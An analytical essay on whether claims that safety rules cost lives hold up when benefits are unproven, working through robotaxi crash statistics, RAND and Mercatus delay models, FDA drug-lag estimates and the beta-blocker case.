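# Judging arguments that safety rules cost lives when the safety benefit is unproven

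## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Safety rules often keep a new product off the market, or restrict its use, until somebody shows that it works or that it does no harm. Critics of these rules argue that the delay also harms people. If a medicine prevents deaths, some people who would have survived with it die each month it is unavailable. The same applies to a car that crashes less often than human drivers do, or an AI system that spots a cancer a doctor would miss. The *cost of delay* means the deaths and injuries that a beneficial technology would have prevented while a rule held it back. The opposite danger is *premature trust*, which means relying on a technology before the evidence shows that it is safer or more effective than what it replaces. People have argued about how to weigh the two since the early 1970s, first over drugs, then over driverless cars, and now over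 AI.

Most current examples of the argument involve driverless cars. *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (Stossel, 2026), a column for Reason, is about a New York State bill that would require a human driver at the wheel of every vehicle for hire. Stossel pointed out that crashes kill about 100 Americans a day and concluded that politicians who delay the cars "have blood on their hands". *Minneapolis should welcome Waymo's self-driving cars* (Rozenshtein, 2025) credited the cars with "proven safety improvements". *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) made the case for them in Britain this October, after a trade union asked for a slower rollout.

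Zipper (2026) disagrees with these in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. After interviewing independent researchers, Zipper concluded that nobody yet knows whether a ride in a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same ride with a person driving. One of the researchers, the engineering professor Henry Liu, was "quite confident" that driverless trips will eventually be safer, but said there was too little information to tell whether they are safer today. Both statements can be true, and much of the dispute comes from people treating one as a rebuttal of the other.

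### The premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The technology saves lives, compared with what people would use without it.
2. The rule delays the technology.
3. So the rule costs lives.

The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* disparagingly calls this "straightforward moral arithmetic", but the logic is sound. Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept that some people die because of the rule. However, the premises take a lot for granted.

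Premise 1 compares what happens with the new technology to a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without it. The premise has to be true of the version that would have been on the road during the delay, not just of a better version expected in ten years. Liu accepts the premise for the future but withholds judgment about the present, so Liu's confidence can't support a claim about lives lost this year.

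Premise 2 requires comparing how quickly the technology would spread with and without the rule, because a rule causes no delay if nobody is ready to sell what it prohibits. According to The New Republic, the three main American robotaxi companies run fewer than 4,000 vehicles in a country with 285 million registered ones. One industry forecast gives driverless vehicles 0.5 percent of the American light-vehicle market by 2035. If factory capacity and prices set that pace, removing a rule saves far fewer people than the national death toll suggests.

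The conclusion that a rule causes deaths counts only the rule's harms. A rule that delays good products may also stop bad ones, so deciding whether it should go is a fourth step, which requires an estimate of what the rule prevents. This step is easier than usual in Stossel's example, because the New York bill's sponsor, Senator Luis Sepulveda, defends the bill mainly as protection for more than 100,000 drivers' jobs. If a rule prevents few injuries, that benefit does little to offset the deaths it may cause. Rules meant to catch dangerous products are harder to dismiss this way.

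### Four things "unproven" can mean

People who reply that the benefit is unproven may have quite different gaps in mind, and each gap calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes a safety benefit is unproven because nobody has tested the product in the conditions that matter. When Rozenshtein called the safety improvements proven, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had only just begun testing in Minneapolis, with human safety drivers behind the wheel. It had not yet tested its cars in a Minnesota winter, and its record came mostly from places like Phoenix, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snowstorms are rarely a problem.

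A second possibility is that somebody has tested the technology, but on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as tumour shrinkage stands in for survival in cancer trials. The headline of Stossel's column is about killing people, but its evidence is an 88 percent drop in property-damage insurance claims and a 92 percent drop in injury claims. Claims surely carry some information about deaths, but a fleet could avoid thousands of scrapes at 20 miles per hour and still do no better than human drivers in the rare high-speed crashes that kill.

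Opponents of the cars also rely on surrogates. In 2018 Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American campaign group, argued from "disengagements", the times a human takes over from the software during a test. Waymo had reported 63 of them in some 350,000 miles on Californian roads, and Marchand took this as a sign that its cars were not yet as safe as human drivers. The R Street Institute's *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* gives good reasons to distrust the measure. Companies define a disengagement differently, and having a safety driver on board lets a company send the car to places it is still learning to handle, which raises the count without putting anyone in more danger.

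*Self-reported evidence* means safety or benefit figures that the developer or seller collected, selected or analysed, such as the claim in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Liu complained to Zipper about this kind of evidence: "We don't have the raw data." Waymo disputes that and points to the crash and location data it publishes. Self-reported figures can still be right. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, the legal scholars Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) call Waymo's data self-reported and its human baselines contestable, but they don't doubt that its cars crash less in routine driving. Since Zipper wrote, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) has reported an independent study covering about 50 million miles, so it is no longer fair to object that the claim about crashes in general comes only from the seller.

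It would be a fair objection to a claim about deaths, if the seller made one, but here the real obstacle is the size of the sample. A spokesperson for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, told Zipper that Tesla's and Zoox's robotaxi services had produced too little data for any conclusion whatever. Waymo has driven much further, and for fatal crashes that is still not enough. The arithmetic shows why. American roads see about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, by the figures that Walker Smith and Wansley use, and Waymo had covered about 200 million miles by February 2026. Ordinary drivers would have had about 2.66 fatal crashes over that distance. Suppose that such crashes happen independently of one another at a steady rate. The chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous as ordinary drivers would get through the whole distance without a single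 one is then

e^(−2.66) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percent.

So even with no fatal crashes, that mileage would not meet the usual scientific standard of less than 5 percent. Meeting it would take about 225 million miles without a fatal crash, and more if there were one. This also assumes that the fleet drives the same mix of roads as everyone else, which Waymo's doesn't.

Researchers who have studied the question ask for much more. In a 2016 study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that proof could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions (the abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*). The engineer Philip Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone knows how fatalities turn out. Waymo's own director of safety research agrees that the company hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions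 about fatal crashes alone.

### Mistaken approval and mistaken refusal

A *mistaken approval* is permitting something that turns out to be useless or harmful. Statisticians call this a false positive, or Type I error. A *mistaken refusal* is blocking or delaying something that turns out to be beneficial, which they call a false negative, or Type II error. For example, suppose someone finds cooked chicken in the fridge and can't remember when it went in. Eating it when it has gone off is a mistaken approval, and throwing it away when it is still good is a mistaken refusal.

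A household that throws out all food older than two days will seldom fall ill but will waste a lot, while one that eats anything without visible mould will waste little but fall ill more often. Switching from one habit to the other makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. To make both rarer, the household needs better information, such as a date on the lid.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily people discover them. Someone who eats bad chicken soon finds out, but never learns that the chicken they threw out was good. Reason's *The Slow Approval of Self-Driving Cars Is Costing Lives* makes this point about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. An approval that goes wrong brings headlines and congressional inquiries, while the patients who die waiting don't know what would have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to go slowly even when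 faster approval would save more people.

I think this is best read as a point about officials' incentives, because it isn't evidence about whether a particular drug or car works. The victims of a harmful drug can also be just as anonymous as the victims of delay, for example when the drug slightly raises the number of heart attacks among patients, many of whom would have had one anyway.

When proof of a benefit is missing, one can conclude less than either side would like. Suppose that driverless cars really had half the fatal crash rate of ordinary drivers. Over 200 million miles they would average 1.33 fatal crashes, and by the same calculation as before, they would have two or more about 38 percent of the time. That record would look much like that of ordinary drivers, so an observer would report no proven benefit even though the benefit was real.

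Missing proof of a benefit counts against a technology only when someone has run a test large enough to find the benefit and has not found it. Missing proof of harm calls for the same caution. The R Street Institute piece from 2018 included the question "Why rip AVs off the roads when no one has been harmed?" about Waymo's driverless cars (autonomous vehicles, or AVs) in Arizona. That year, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the same state. Neither her death nor the earlier absence of deaths showed much about how safe Waymo's cars were.

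### From the drug lag to AI

The modern argument began with medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, and that patients had lost more by going without useful drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell drew attention to drugs that British doctors could prescribe years before American doctors could. This delay became known as the "drug lag".

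By 2016 a regulator was making the argument about self-driving cars. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked an industry audience: "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" RAND researchers soon built a model to answer the question. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) collected the claims companies made in those years. Tesla announced that making all cars worldwide as safe as its own would save about 900,000 lives a year. Waymo's chief executive predicted 1.25 million fewer deaths a year, roughly the total number of road deaths worldwide.

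Bailey and Erickson object that such totals depend on driverless cars working equally well on every country's roads, including unmarked roads under constant repair. They also object to treating the cars as the only remedy, when seat belts, roundabouts and drink-driving laws had been bringing deaths down for decades.

The medical version of the argument is still in use. In December 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quoted two writers who had applied it to cars and reached opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon, writing in the *New York Times*, recalled that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and wanted driverless cars expanded on the same principle. The other writer, who had co-written a book on driving automation, thought that a drug trial with as many deaths as road testing has had would have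 been stopped long ago, and was not convinced by the answer that human drivers would have caused deaths and injuries anyway. But doctors judge a drug by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who didn't, so the number of deaths among treated patients means little without the number in the other group. The neurosurgeon's principle relies on that comparison, but Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to make it for deaths.

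The latest version of the argument is about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked through the case for advanced AI in detail. Premise 1 has become harder to check, because Wardell could point to medicines that British patients were already taking, while Rosekind was talking about cars still in testing, and much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built.

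### What "delay" means under three kinds of US law

Premise 2 depends on what the law makes people wait for, and American law starts from a different place in each field.

A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it. Delay here means the years of trials the FDA requires plus the months it spends reviewing them, and it affects nearly every patient outside a trial. Part of that time can't be cut without losing evidence that the drug works, because that evidence comes from the same trials that delay it.

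Vehicles go on sale without any such permission. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. NHTSA issues no approvals, according to *OVSC Mission*, the agency's description of its compliance office. Each year the office buys some vehicles from ordinary dealers and has independent laboratories test them. If a defect turns up later, the agency can investigate and seek a recall, which for a driverless car may be only a software update. European countries do require approval before sale.

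So federal rules delay some automated cars more than others. Walker Smith and Wansley explain that a company that puts its driving system into a standard car generally needs no federal exemption, while one that builds an unconventional vehicle may need one. NHTSA left some exemption requests undecided until the applicants gave up, though in 2025 it promised to move faster and soon granted one to Zoox. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency has since proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. The federal government isn't only loosening rules, though. It is also preparing new ones on how the cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

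State rules also differ. Arizona requires little more than a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the vehicles comply with the law. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service, and it can refuse or withdraw them. Cities can cause delays too, as when New York's mayor recently let Waymo's testing permit expire. People who claim that "regulation" delays driverless cars therefore have to specify the rule, the place and the kind of vehicle before anyone can estimate the delay.

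No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing most AI systems, including chatbots and general-purpose models. The main exceptions are AI systems in products that the law already regulates, such as diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. Elsewhere, delay can mean that a developer holds a model back for its own tests, or that a hospital waits before adopting one. It can also mean the effect of a proposed licensing rule or pause, in which case premise 2 is a forecast about a rule that does not exist yet.

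## Writing the claim out as a calculation

Any figure for the lives a rule has cost is the product of four numbers, even when the person quoting it has only seen the result:

deaths from delay = B × s × f × d

B is the baseline number of deaths each year from the problem the technology addresses, and s is the share of that problem the technology would reach, such as the share of all miles that driverless cars would drive. Within that share, the technology would prevent a fraction f of the deaths. The rule itself causes d years of delay. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, overestimating each by a factor of two makes the estimated number of deaths 16 times too high.

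Official death records usually supply B, and the common mistake is to count over too wide an area. The New York bill that Stossel attacked covers vehicles for hire in one state, so the national figure of 100 road deaths a day is too broad. Calculations that run for decades also need a baseline for future years. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that deaths per 100 million miles on American roads fell from 3.35 in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024. Driverless cars contributed almost nothing to this fall of nearly two-thirds. If the fall continues, anyone who holds the human death rate constant for 30 years will credit driverless cars with lives that improvements in ordinary cars would have saved.

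Evidence for s comes from fleet sizes, production plans and sales. People inflate s by assuming that everyone gets the technology at once, as in the corporate forecasts that Bailey and Erickson collected.

Estimating f requires comparing the technology with what people would otherwise use, in the same conditions and preferably with deaths as the outcome. The statistic that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes can't replace this comparison, though people often treat all of those crashes as preventable. It only counts crashes in which a person made a mistake, and the technology wouldn't necessarily prevent all of them. A computer makes its own mistakes and can't always avoid a drunk driver coming the other way.

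The last number, d, is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe the same place with and without the rule. The best evidence comes from a company that was ready to launch but had to wait, or from a similar place without the rule. Inflated estimates of d include all the time since somebody first promised the technology, even years when nobody had a product to sell.

### One year of Waymo's driving

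Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is nearly 4 million miles a week, or 200 million a year. Americans as a whole drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and 39,345 people died on the roads in 2024, by the figures Scanlon and colleagues use. If ordinary drivers covered Waymo's yearly distance at the average death rate, the expected number of deaths would be

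200 million × (1.20 / 100 million) = 2.4.

Suppose a rule took every Waymo off the road for a year, and that the cars would otherwise have prevented every death that human drivers would cause over the same miles. Waymo drives about 0.006 percent of American miles, so in a year when about 40,000 people died on the roads, the rule would lead to two or three more deaths. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. The true figure may therefore be lower, since Waymo's cars replace less human driving than their total mileage suggests.

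Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). With 20,000 cars, each driving as much as it does now, the same calculation gives 12 deaths a year.

The case for the present fleet is much stronger when we count injuries. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles, which would be about 620 a year at the current mileage. The estimate is self-reported, but even if it were double the true number, a year without the cars would still mean about 300 more injury-causing crashes.

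### Whether a lost year ever comes back

Supporters of faster deployment have a good reply to the figure of 2.4. A new technology starts small and grows, so a one-year delay at the start may also delay every later stage by a year, including widespread use.

For example, a technology might handle 25 percent of driving in its first year, 50 percent in its second, 75 percent in its third and all of it from the fourth year on. A rule that delays the start by a year would leave the technology 25 percentage points below that schedule in each of the first four years. Together, these shortfalls equal one full year of the technology handling all driving.

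The same is true of any adoption curve that rises to a ceiling and stays there. If A(t) is the share the technology has reached at time t, and the rule moves the whole curve back by d years, the total shortfall is

∫ [A(t) − A(t − d)] dt = d × A_max

where A_max is the ceiling. It makes no difference how long the climb takes. If driverless cars eventually cover 80 percent of American miles and prevent half of the deaths on them, a year's delay costs 39,345 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 15,700 lives, most of them decades from now. Both 2.4 and 15,700 are correct answers to the question of what a year's delay costs. The smaller number is the loss during that year, and the larger one is the eventual loss if the curve never catches up.

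An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) goes straight to the larger kind of number. The author supposes that widespread driverless cars would cut annual road deaths from 42,000 to 41,000, and infers that regulators would be killing a thousand people, on net, for every year they delay. The author admits not knowing the real numbers, but the inference also requires the whole curve to shift a year later for every year of delay, and the essay gives no reason to expect that.

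A curve shifts rigidly when every later step has to wait for what the rule blocks. New drugs come fairly close, because nearly all patients have to wait for approval and most doctors start learning to use a drug only after that. A worldwide ban on driverless cars would probably have a similar effect if companies needed experience on public roads to improve them.

A delayed rollout catches up when its main bottleneck is something other than the rule and keeps easing during the delay. If a city shuts Waymo out for a year, the company can keep improving its software in Phoenix and arrive later with more and better cars. While cars are scarce, a local ban may not reduce the number in service nationally, because cars meant for one city can work in another. The loss is then only the difference between the deaths the cars would have prevented in the first city and the deaths they prevent in the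 second.

Delay can also do more harm than postponing a drug's benefits by a fixed time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distinguishes drug lag from "drug loss", when a company never develops a drug because it doesn't expect sales to justify the cost of getting approval. Patients then lose all of the drug's benefit.

The rules on driverless cars obviously cause some delay for Waymo in New York, where its testing permit lapsed. But a demanding permit system evidently doesn't keep the cars out of California, which had 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, according to Hubbard. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo sometimes needs only months to get from mapping a city to selling rides, but that progress is much slower in places that have no rules on robotaxis. Whatever the law, the company also has to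 pay for the vehicles. It recently borrowed $5 billion to expand, and Stumpf points out that it needs remote operators as well as cars.

This suggests that for most of the country d is well below the number of years people have been waiting, though it doesn't give a national value for d.

### RAND's *The Enemy of Good*

*The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves wrote for RAND in 2017, is the best-known attempt to calculate the whole curve. It compares three policies. Improve10, the most permissive, lets consumers use automated cars as soon as the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. Improve75 and Improve90 make consumers wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer.

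To compare the policies, Kalra and Groves built a model that counts road deaths year by year with and without automated cars. It doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists what the user has to supply: traffic growth, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, the speed and extent of adoption, the effect on how much people travel, how safe the automated cars are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades. They then ran 500 scenarios with different combinations of these inputs.

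They also assumed that the cars improve with use. Driving software learns from the situations it encounters, so a large fleet on many kinds of road should improve faster than a few test cars. Because the cars go on sale earlier under Improve10, they also get better sooner.

Improve10 saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all the scenarios over about 15 years, and in all of them over about 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the report's estimate of a long-run difference of more than half a million lives in many cases.

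RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, works through one pair of scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent better than the average human | nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80 percent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

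The late cars start 20 years behind, but buyers adopt them faster, so they are only 10 years behind when they reach 80 percent of miles driven. Waiting still causes 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay.

Most of that gap comes from starting the adoption curve 20 years sooner, and little of it from learning through use. The early cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers in 2035, and the late ones are nearly perfect by 2040, so experience on the road brings nearly perfect cars forward by about five years.

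Improve10 saved more lives than waiting in all 500 scenarios over the long run, but the assumptions nearly guarantee this. If a car is safer than a human driver, each mile it drives in a person's place saves lives on average, unless cheap rides lead people to travel much more. If the car also learns by driving, starting early saves even more. Waiting can only save as many lives if the cars would improve quickly without many of them on the road, and *The Enemy of Good* dismisses that possibility as implausible.

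Large improvements before widespread use look less implausible now. Waymo's safety figures, which Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) repeats, show 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. If these figures are roughly right, one company has made most of the improvement that RAND's stricter policies would require, with a few thousand cars. Those cars carried paying passengers, so this isn't quite what Kalra and Groves meant by waiting. Still, it weakens the claim that the cars can't get much better until millions of people use them.

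A more basic limitation is that all three policies start with cars that are already safer than human drivers. The calculation shows what would follow from releasing such cars early, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular car is one of them. If the car is 10 percent more dangerous than a human driver, f is negative, and the formula counts the deaths that early release causes. Those deaths might still be worth accepting if the car improved fast enough afterwards, but showing this would require a separate forecast, which Improve10's better result doesn't provide.

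Kalra and Groves knew this. RAND's summary acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling whether a car is safer than a human driver, and Kalra asked how anyone could know this before the cars are in wide use. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 10 percent below the human average. The fleet would have to drive roughly 50 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing this at the usual 5 percent significance level. Waymo would take about 250 years to drive that far at its present mileage. Injuries are more common, so a difference in injury rates would show up much sooner, but RAND's totals are in lives.

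A year earlier, Kalra (2016) had used the same difficulty to argue for wider release. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover the distance for a basic test of death rates, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. That is a good reason to want more cars on the road, but only as a way to collect evidence, and it applies just as much to cars that turn out to be dangerous as to safe ones.

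The report's recommendation is also milder than its reputation. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. The report therefore suggests that a "middle ground" between barely better and nearly perfect may save the most lives. RAND funded the work with gifts from its supporters and operating income. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but stated that neither the spouse nor those companies influenced the report.

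People still use this argument. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, a group of people who were hurt or lost relatives in crashes, proposed that automated cars should be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. Ten times safer means 90 percent safer, so the proposal is close to RAND's strictest policy, except that it would allow supervised pilots at lower levels of safety. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal, treats RAND's finding as the academic version of the strongest objection to it.

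### The Mercatus delay model

*The Enemy of Good* compares release dates and leaves open what any actual rule would do to them. A slightly older model tried to put a death toll on one particular proposal. In 2016 NHTSA raised the idea of approving automated vehicles before they went on sale. Thierer and Watney (2016), in *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, opposed it on behalf of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, which also published their comment. They estimated these extra deaths over the whole period of adoption:

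| Assumed slowdown | Extra deaths | Years until adoption is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 15,500 | 31 |
| 10 percent | 34,600 | 33 |
| 25 percent | 112,400 | 40 |

The percentages in the left-hand column are assumptions. Thierer and Watney wrote that nobody could predict how much slower adoption would be under such a system, so they left d open in the formula, picked several rates, and calculated the deaths for each. Their model gives 3,000 deaths if pre-market approval slows adoption by 1 percent and 378,500 if it slows adoption by 50 percent.

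Thierer and Watney list their other assumptions in an appendix. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve that starts in 2017 and would take 30 years without the rule. Traffic grows by 2 percent a year, and human drivers continue to kill 1.106 people per 100 million miles. Automated cars are twice as safe as human drivers at the start and ten times as safe after 30 years. They replace at most 95 percent of human driving, and each one drives one and a half times as far as an ordinary car. Thierer and Watney included the extra distance to avoid exaggerating the deaths from delay.

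A slowdown in this model stretches the adoption curve instead of shifting it. With a 10 percent slowdown, there is no delay at the start, but the delay grows every year and reaches about three years by the end. An approval process that took several years would shift the curve, because it would hold up the first cars and then let adoption proceed. Stretching makes more sense if the agency also had to approve each new model and software update, as Thierer and Watney feared, but they had no evidence for a particular percentage.

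The evidence that the cars would be twice as safe from the start was weak. Thierer and Watney borrowed the assumption from an academic paper and supported it with the record of Tesla's Autopilot, which had covered 222 million miles with one death in the United States. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a person supervises, so its record can't show how safe a car is with nobody at the wheel. The sample was also small, as they conceded. At the human death rate in their own model, 222 million miles of driving would produce about 2.5 deaths on average, and one or none about 30 percent of the time by chance.

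Events since then provide a rough check on the timetable. NHTSA never introduced pre-market approval, so adoption should have followed the faster of the two curves. In 2026, nearly a third of the way through the 30 years, Waymo drives about 0.006 percent of American miles. State rules may have held the cars back a little, but most of the delay came from the difficulty of building a car that could drive itself. If NHTSA had adopted pre-market approval in 2016, critics could have blamed it for deaths that would have happened anyway.

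By 2019 the claim came with fewer caveats. In *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles*, also for Mercatus, Huddleston and Skorup (2019) told a congressional committee that researchers at Mercatus and RAND "have found" that delay could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of lives. They attached a comment that used both models to support exemptions from vehicle standards, including one requested by General Motors. Neither model estimates how much sooner Americans would adopt automated cars if General Motors got its exemption.

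### The $10 trillion estimate for faster drug approval

This year's most prominent calculation about drugs, in *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, is expressed in dollars. The economist Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote the paper with colleagues. He is a senior fellow at Unleash Prosperity, which campaigns for free-market policies. The paper's publisher was Unleash Prosperity Now, which the group's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) describes as its "advocacy affiliate".

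Philipson (2026) explained the reasoning in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*. Patients often value a medical product at far more than its price, in the way that someone might pay $100 for a year of brushing their teeth when a toothbrush costs $5. Philipson puts the ratio for medical products at around 15. American sales of drugs, biologics and devices came to about $676 billion in 2024, and

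$676 billion × 15 ≈ $10 trillion,

which is also the headline value of cutting one year from the approval process. For cuts of one to six years, Philipson gives a range of $10 trillion to $49 trillion. Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention*, reports $4 trillion to $61 trillion from the same study, for consumers and producers combined.

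The adoption-curve argument applies here too. The $10 trillion is roughly what all the medical products now in use are worth to Americans in a year, and Philipson counts all of it as the benefit of approving products a year faster. But most of those products have been on sale for years, so no reform can make them arrive earlier. The calculation therefore makes sense only for a future generation of products worth as much as today's. Each would arrive a year sooner, and the gains would build up over the decades it took them to replace what patients use now. A dollar of benefit that far away is usually worth less than a dollar today. Because $10 trillion is about a third of annual US economic output, readers could easily mistake it for a gain they would notice soon.

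The estimate also depends on which stage the year is cut from. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes the cut as a year off the FDA's "drug review process", but the agency's final review takes only 10 to 12 months, according to the Cato Institute. The clinical trials before it can take up to nine years, according to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). Cutting a whole year therefore means shortening trials, and Philipson wants to shorten the ones that test effectiveness. Philipson argues that these trials measure the benefit to an average patient, while real patients differ in the risks they will accept, and that the FDA already lets doctors use their own judgment when they prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use.

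That may be a good reason to let some patients choose earlier. But the ratio of 15 comes from a market in which drugs had to pass effectiveness trials, and it may not hold for drugs that skipped part of them. Philipson, like RAND, assumes that the products work. Philipson's calculation also attributes the full year to the FDA, but companies would presumably run some of the trials anyway, because insurers and doctors want to know whether a drug works before they pay for it or prescribe it.

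Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) has since said that faster approval could save "hundreds of millions of years of life", and credited the study with helping to launch an FDA reform that followed three weeks later. Economists often convert money into life-years by dividing by a fixed value. At $100,000 per year of life, the estimate of $10 trillion to $49 trillion becomes 100 million to 490 million years. If Unleash Prosperity got its number this way, it is the same estimate in different units and provides no separate evidence that anyone would live longer.

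Philipson had earlier done a more careful calculation of the same kind with Berndt and two other colleagues. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* examined the effects of a 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. They estimated a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs approved under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons cost no more than about 56,000 years of life. The study covered a smaller change than the one Philipson now proposes, so the totals aren't comparable. But it examined a speed-up that had already happened, and it subtracted the harm from mistaken approvals.

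## Checking the record: when drug delays and early drug approvals cost lives

The calculations from RAND and Philipson apply only to products that work. When it's uncertain whether a product works, a good place to start is the *base rate*, which is how often earlier products that looked as promising at the same stage turned out to be beneficial. Medicine has the best records of this because drug companies have to run trials and the FDA keeps lists of what it approved and what later left the market.

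### Finding a base rate

A drug's chance of success depends heavily on its stage of testing. Regulators eventually approve only about 12 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials, according to a statement from biotech investors in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026). In data from 2011 to 2020, BIO, an American industry association, found that about 58 percent of drug programmes in phase 3, the large final trials, went on to apply for approval.

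The definition of success also matters, because approved drugs differ widely in how much they help. Hwang (2026), in *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, gave Congress preliminary results for new cancer drugs that American, European or Japanese regulators approved between 2019 and 2025. On a scale that European oncologists use to rate clinical benefit, 37 percent of the drugs that originated in China provided substantial benefit, compared with 16 percent of the others. Yet the FDA took longer to review the Chinese drugs, 12 months compared with 7. Someone judging by the mixed reputation of Chinese trials would have expected the Chinese drugs to help less often, although companies may have sought approval abroad only for their best ones.

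A claim about a drug may rest on evidence such as tumour shrinkage in a trial with no comparison group. The base rate for that claim is the share of all products approved on similar evidence over some period that later delivered the claimed benefit. The count has to include products that failed and left the market. Each side of this argument has a favourite famous case. Such cases are a poor substitute for a base rate because people remember them for how they ended, but they show in detail how each kind of mistake happens.

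### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart by blocking the effects of adrenaline. By the mid-1970s, European trials suggested that they kept people alive after a heart attack, but the FDA first approved one for that use, timolol, in late 1981. Wardell, the pharmacologist who publicised the drug lag, had estimated that a British beta-blocker called practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. A larger estimate, usually attributed to the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna, is that a seven-year delay led to as many as 119,000 deaths, or 17,000 a year.

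Two trials found that beta-blockers reduced deaths among heart attack survivors. In a Norwegian trial published in April 1981, doctors randomly assigned 1,884 survivors to timolol or a placebo. Of the 945 patients on timolol, 98 died, compared with 152 of the 939 on placebo. An American trial of another beta-blocker, propranolol, was stopped early, in October 1981, because the drug was working. In that trial, 138 of 1,916 patients died on propranolol and 188 of 1,921 on placebo.

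The national death toll is the difference in death rates multiplied by the number of patients treated each year and the years of delay. The difference was 5.8 percentage points in the Norwegian trial and 2.6 in the American one. Doctors would have had to treat about 170,000 patients to prevent 10,000 deaths if the Norwegian result held across the United States, or about 390,000 if the American one did.

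The number of patients is the weakest part of the estimate. Propranolol had been on sale in the United States since the late 1960s for other heart conditions, so doctors could already prescribe it to heart attack survivors. Many didn't, even after the trials. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues studied older heart attack survivors in New Jersey between 1987 and 1992 and found that only 21 percent of those who should have received a beta-blocker got one. If the figure of 17,000 deaths a year assumes that every suitable patient would have taken the drug, it falls to about 3,600 at that rate of prescribing.

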